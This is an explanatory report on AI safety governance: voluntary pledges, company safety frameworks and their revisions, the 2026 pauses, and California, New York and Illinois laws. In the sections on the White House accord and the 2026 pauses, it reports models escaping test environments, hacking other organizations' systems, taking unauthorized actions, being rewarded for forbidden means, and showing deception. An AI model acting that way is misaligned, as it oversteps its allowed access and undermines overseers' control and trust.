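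The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

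Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's extra two months probably do not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the promises better. If so, their high scores partly reflect things they would have done without a pledge.

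Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

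A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. They considered this rule fair because the companies had made their promises publicly and had spoken in favor of transparency. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and publish nothing about it, since details might help a thief. The 17% is therefore better evidence of limited disclosure than of weak security.

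Secrecy only partly excuses the eleven companies' scores of zero, because at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three indicators. Some of the eleven also had less to keep secret. Meta was letting anyone download the weights of its main models, and several others mostly did not develop their own models.

Other scoring rules made companies look better. Companies that produced no audio or images received full credit for marking such content, which raised the average score for that commitment from 84% among the eight companies that did produce it to 92% overall. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also relied on companies' own descriptions of their actions, so the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 53%.

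An earlier survey had similar results. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

The study's cutoff came 20 days before Biden left office, so it cannot show whether companies did less after the change of administration. Some of the promised work continued, such as the testing agreements, and some of it had commercial value. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which potential customers would want to know anyway.

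### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments obtained a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they announced at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. The original 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Unlike the 2023 signatories, this group included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

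Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. It had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. Companies also agreed to be open about how they were keeping these promises, except for information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive. Each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them.

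Ten of the 16 original signatories kept the main promise, to publish a safety framework, roughly on time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the French summit. These were the ten signatories plus Nvidia and the startup Magic. The original signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of them may have published safety documents that METR did not think qualified.

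The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all released their frameworks in roughly the last week before the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed, so the pledge did not cause those. xAI published only a draft as the summit opened, and planned to release a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and released the final version in August 2025.

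Checking whether a company has published a framework is easy, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published a first, brief safety report about three weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the governments had not appointed a body to hear complaints or decide how much transparency was enough. By then governments were also paying less attention to safety. France had named its summit the AI Action Summit and focused it more on investment and adoption, and US Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

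Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as evidence, fit each company's line of business, and allow the public to verify them, for instance through a transparency report six months after signing. The Seoul commitments partly met these recommendations. They required companies to publish a specific document by a set date, so outsiders could identify within weeks which companies were late. The 2023 pledges included no such requirement, so a research team needed hundreds of documents to produce a score that is open to dispute.

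### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration obtained its own pledge on September 29, 2026, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had earlier disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, in some cases breaking into other organizations' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Later announcements of the accord list SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of pledges, did not sign.

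Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should set up for its frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
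2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3, after the companies met with its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.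 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The external auditor is an improvement on the earlier pledges, which assigned no outsider to check compliance. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Press accounts mention no duty to publish the findings. Unless companies choose to publish them, researchers who try to score compliance with the accord will face the same lack of evidence that Wang and colleagues did.

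The accord also depends heavily on the current administration. Trump signed it, and his task force negotiated the deadlines. A later president could disband the task force immediately. The companies' promises would remain, as they did after Biden left office, but no official would follow up on them.

### The bill that the Senate did not pass

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would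 have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure does not show how many senators supported it. Cruz argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of differing state laws.

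Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. But early on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar's talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election.

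### Whether pledges lead to laws or replace them

People who favor pledges often see them as preparation for law. Companies can try out different practices before legislators choose among them, and they have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. In 2023 companies promised to red-team their models, and 101 days later Biden's order required them to report the results of such tests. After Seoul, safety frameworks became common among large developers. California made them compulsory in 2025, when, according to the law's text, major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. Signatories of the 2026 accord also accepted that it might "over time" make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

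Critics worry that a pledge makes a law seem unnecessary, an argument with a long history in environmental policy as well. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for the biggest stock market listings in history would voluntarily put safety ahead of shareholder profit. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the critics some support on the day of the signing, when he would not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles." The signatories and their allies also disagreed about what the accord meant. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while Trump's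 adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

Johnson used the accord as a reason to wait, but his remarks do not show that it stopped a law. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed it, and Cruz's objections were about the board's powers and state laws. The White House was also unlikely to support a binding rule. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Trump canceled a signing event for an earlier version of his testing order, which was itself voluntary, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. The 2023 pledges also do not easily explain why Congress has not made their promises into law, since Congress passes few major technology laws of any kind.

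Pledges seem to have led to binding duties mainly where officials already wanted such duties, as in Biden's White House and California's legislature. Where officials did not want them, a pledge may have been the only option. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and judges that companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, but includes them because in practice they are what governs the most capable AI systems.

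Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his bill. He will have a stronger argument for compulsory rules if companies miss the accord's deadlines, but if they meet them, opponents can say that self-regulation is working.

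## Safety policies that companies set for themselves

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but each writes its own and can rewrite it at any time, so a framework can weaken without any change of government. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developers still decide most of what goes into it.

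### How a threshold works

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In all three, the company promised that if tests showed a model had a specified dangerous ability, it would add certain safeguards, or stop until it had them. This let companies make promises about abilities that no model yet had, and put off most of the work until one did.

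OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets by itself. OpenAI must then guard the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model counts as Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical threshold, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

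A model reached this threshold in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical. The company had also found that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to get that label, and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

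OpenAI controlled every step. Its staff tested the model, its executives decided what the results meant, and the company wrote the standard that would let work resume. It seems to have settled much of that standard only when a model was about to need it, 16 months after promising to halt work if no standard was in place. The Hugging Face breach also makes it hard to tell how much of the pause resulted from the threshold.

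### How the texts changed

| Date | Company | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with no release above "medium" risk after safeguards |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | More flexible testing rules; promise to pause kept |
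| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Following the framework may depend on what rivals do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a risky model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrower security standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Unilateral promise to pause withdrawn; regular risk reports added |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Another rewrite begins |

Anthropic's early revisions mostly loosened its procedures. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In its online revision history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it fell short of its first policy in several small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's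 best performance. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and extended the interval between evaluations partly to avoid rushed testing.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. On May 14 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the threats its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping with weapons, which does not require stealing it. That argument is sensible, but the company still narrowed a requirement just before having to meet it.

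OpenAI's revision of April 2025 drew more criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards and might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already done so. The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels are based on what a model can do without them. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service.

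A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI argued that a rival's careless release would raise the danger to everyone and so limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

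Google DeepMind's February 2025 version contained a similar condition, and Anthropic's 2024 policy had also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. One developer's careless release could therefore give the others grounds to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival, but this would still allow weak safeguards if the rival's were weaker.

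Other critics thought the framework was already weak before the revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had said too little about how much assurance it would require. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it covers only dangers that someone can name and measure in advance. OpenAI said it revised the framework because it was releasing models more often and needed faster tests, and because it expected to soon have models that could cause severe harm without safeguards.

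### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on February 24, 2026, and withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The company wrote in the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering development and release. The promise lasted 889 days, almost twice as long as Biden's executive order on AI.

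In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was "anti-regulatory," and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. As an example of the last problem, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

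By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed a low risk of helping someone make biological weapons. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, the company has usually built a more powerful model. In May 2025 it had dealt with this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution, a burden it considered reasonable. At a higher safety level, the same caution could have required it to stop for years.

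Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet had to choose whether to stop while others continued.

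A promise to stop matters most when rivals keep going, and Anthropic's promise no longer covers that case. In November 2026 a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organizers cited the withdrawn promise. The company argues that one developer might have been unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone, and that defining those levels loosely enough to be easy to meet would have defeated the policy's purpose. It chose to admit the problem openly and rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels. Both sides could be right, in which case the original promise offered less protection than it appeared to.

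Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that its model is safe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has made such an argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither applies if several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

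The policy replaces the old promise with a requirement for more disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets that it grades itself on, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead with a model mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create.

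Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also rewrote a weapons threshold so that a model would need more skill to cross it, but the weapons could be less destructive. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model has to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

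### The pauses and delays of 2026

Anthropic announced no pauses in training during the 29 months when it had promised to pause if necessary, but announced two in the nine months after it withdrew the promise.

In one of two incidents reported in late July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that its model had kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the internet. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for completing a task by forbidden means, and both built tools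 that automatically interrupt dangerous activity.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." His objection also applies to most of what happened later that year.

On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned release because of its own safety tests. But the 2025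 framework set no threshold for deception and listed it only as a subject for further research, so the decision probably depended more on executives' judgment than on a rule they had announced in advance. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month it also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's second pause, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100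 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported.

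As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, to limit how quickly models can be used to build better ones.

These measures would slow AI progress only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate their effects:

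| Measure | Median delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
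| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They note that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two." In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate and compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

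The forecasts measure time gained for the world as a whole. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model much harder to steal, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. That depends on what the staff achieve by January, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

### What moved the policies

Competition best explains the changes to the texts, since all three companies made some promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also told Business Insider, in a statement that Firstpost quotes, that its February decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies have a motive to give this reason, because it puts part of the blame on others. But 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July. They wrote that every company and country faced intense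 pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone together.

The breaches seem to have caused the summer pauses, which began soon afterwards. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed within hours. But the employees were responding to the same breaches, so it is hard to measure the effect of staff pressure separately. Staff pressure may have mattered more in the autumn, after researchers resigned in protest. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that developments since the summer had persuaded him.

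Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of its November delay. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, and that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. One morning's trading cannot show that shareholders will accept a longer delay, particularly one that lets a competitor take the lead.

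The government influenced companies partly by not acting. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for a law that would bind every frontier developer, and on the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Federal officials have also intervened directly, as in June 2026, when they took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

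President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on taking office in January 2025, but no company withdrew its safety framework. OpenAI revised its framework 85 days after the inauguration, but none of its stated reasons concerned the new president. Anthropic's complaint about an "anti-regulatory" climate is the best evidence that national politics mattered, because a company has less reason to abandon a burdensome promise if it expects its rivals to face the same rules soon. But Anthropic had begun loosening its policy in October 2024, while Biden was president. His executive order did not require safeguards, so Anthropic would have faced much the same competition if the order had survived.

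## State laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the AI companies' voluntary promises into law. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws are much milder than the bills their legislatures first passed, but neither state has weakened its law since settling on the final text.

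### What California gave up to get a law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The California Legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," including mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

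OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, according to The New Republic. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical." Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the message hard to reconcile with the veto, because he thought the bill's main effect would have been to make any company that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow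 safety protocols of its own choosing. The complaint about size was probably not decisive, since the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only very large models.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. In a June 2025 report, they favored making companies disclose more and having outsiders check the disclosures. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In a press release, his office described the new version as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. The bill passed the Assembly 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

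| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers covered | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety document | Specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it | Describes the developer's approach to ten subjects |
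| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | None |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger |
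| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No duties |
| New state body | A nine-member board | None |

The most important loss was the duty of care. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company careless even if it followed its own protocol, because the quality of the protocol was only one factor the court would consider. Under SB 53, a company that writes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied. The California Assembly acknowledged in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

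The fines also shrank. SB 1047's largest fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, they could have reached $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The state could also have sued for damages and asked a court to order a company to stop its conduct.

SB 53 does require some things that SB 1047 did not. Developers must publish a report with every new frontier model, and the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which can be more capable than any model released to the public.

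Amendments in the bill's last weeks weakened it further. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that they narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. The final version also dropped the July 2025 draft's requirement for outside audits from 2030. Under another change, developers have to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's separate chapter on whistleblowers defines the same kind of incident more broadly, to include damage to property.

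### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* counts computing used for later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push a model over the threshold. Developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need only publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The section on fines mentions only the larger developers, so the state has little means of punishing a small one that ignores these duties.

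A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use. When it releases a model, it must summarize the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

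"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

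Employees who work on these risks may report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A worker who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their directors about reports every quarter.

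Employees outside the safety teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. An engineer in this group who reports a danger that breaks no law has much weaker protection. SB 1047 would have protected that engineer.

### A company's own rules, enforced by the state

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and then releases one without testing it, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The worst consequence under the Seoul commitments would have been criticism. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

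The company can still delete the promise from its framework. It must review the framework every year and may change it at any time without the state's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prohibit a weaker version, and a company could apparently start following it before telling the public. Keeping the promise on its website while quietly ignoring it would carry a greater legal risk, so companies have an incentive to weaken their promises openly.

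A company can also choose which promises to make enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, and might not have even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because Anthropic published the change with its reasons. However, the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can apply to anything a company publishes.

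OpenAI also has two documents, which led to the most detailed public accusation under SB 53 so far. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. OpenAI said in it that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published tiers for any of its three major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed the missing White House commitments on Anthropic's website, alleged at least three violations.

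OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had caused the most concern that summer. OpenAI may have broken the duty to summarize its assessments at release if it assigned tiers without publishing them, or the duty to follow its framework if it never assigned them. No court has ruled on either point, and three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

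### The first year of SB 53

The public does not know how many safety incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services accepts the reports through its cybersecurity center (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor anonymized totals. The Attorney General has a similar duty for whistleblower reports. The companies' summaries of internal risks are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are thorough.

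Press coverage and state announcements through November 2026 mention no lawsuit or fine under the law. Eleven months is too short to conclude that the state isn't enforcing it, since the Attorney General may be investigating in private. But the state also has limited means of finding violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The OpenAI accusation fits that prediction, because a small nonprofit found the problem by comparing two sets of public documents and could not have found one that OpenAI had left out of both.

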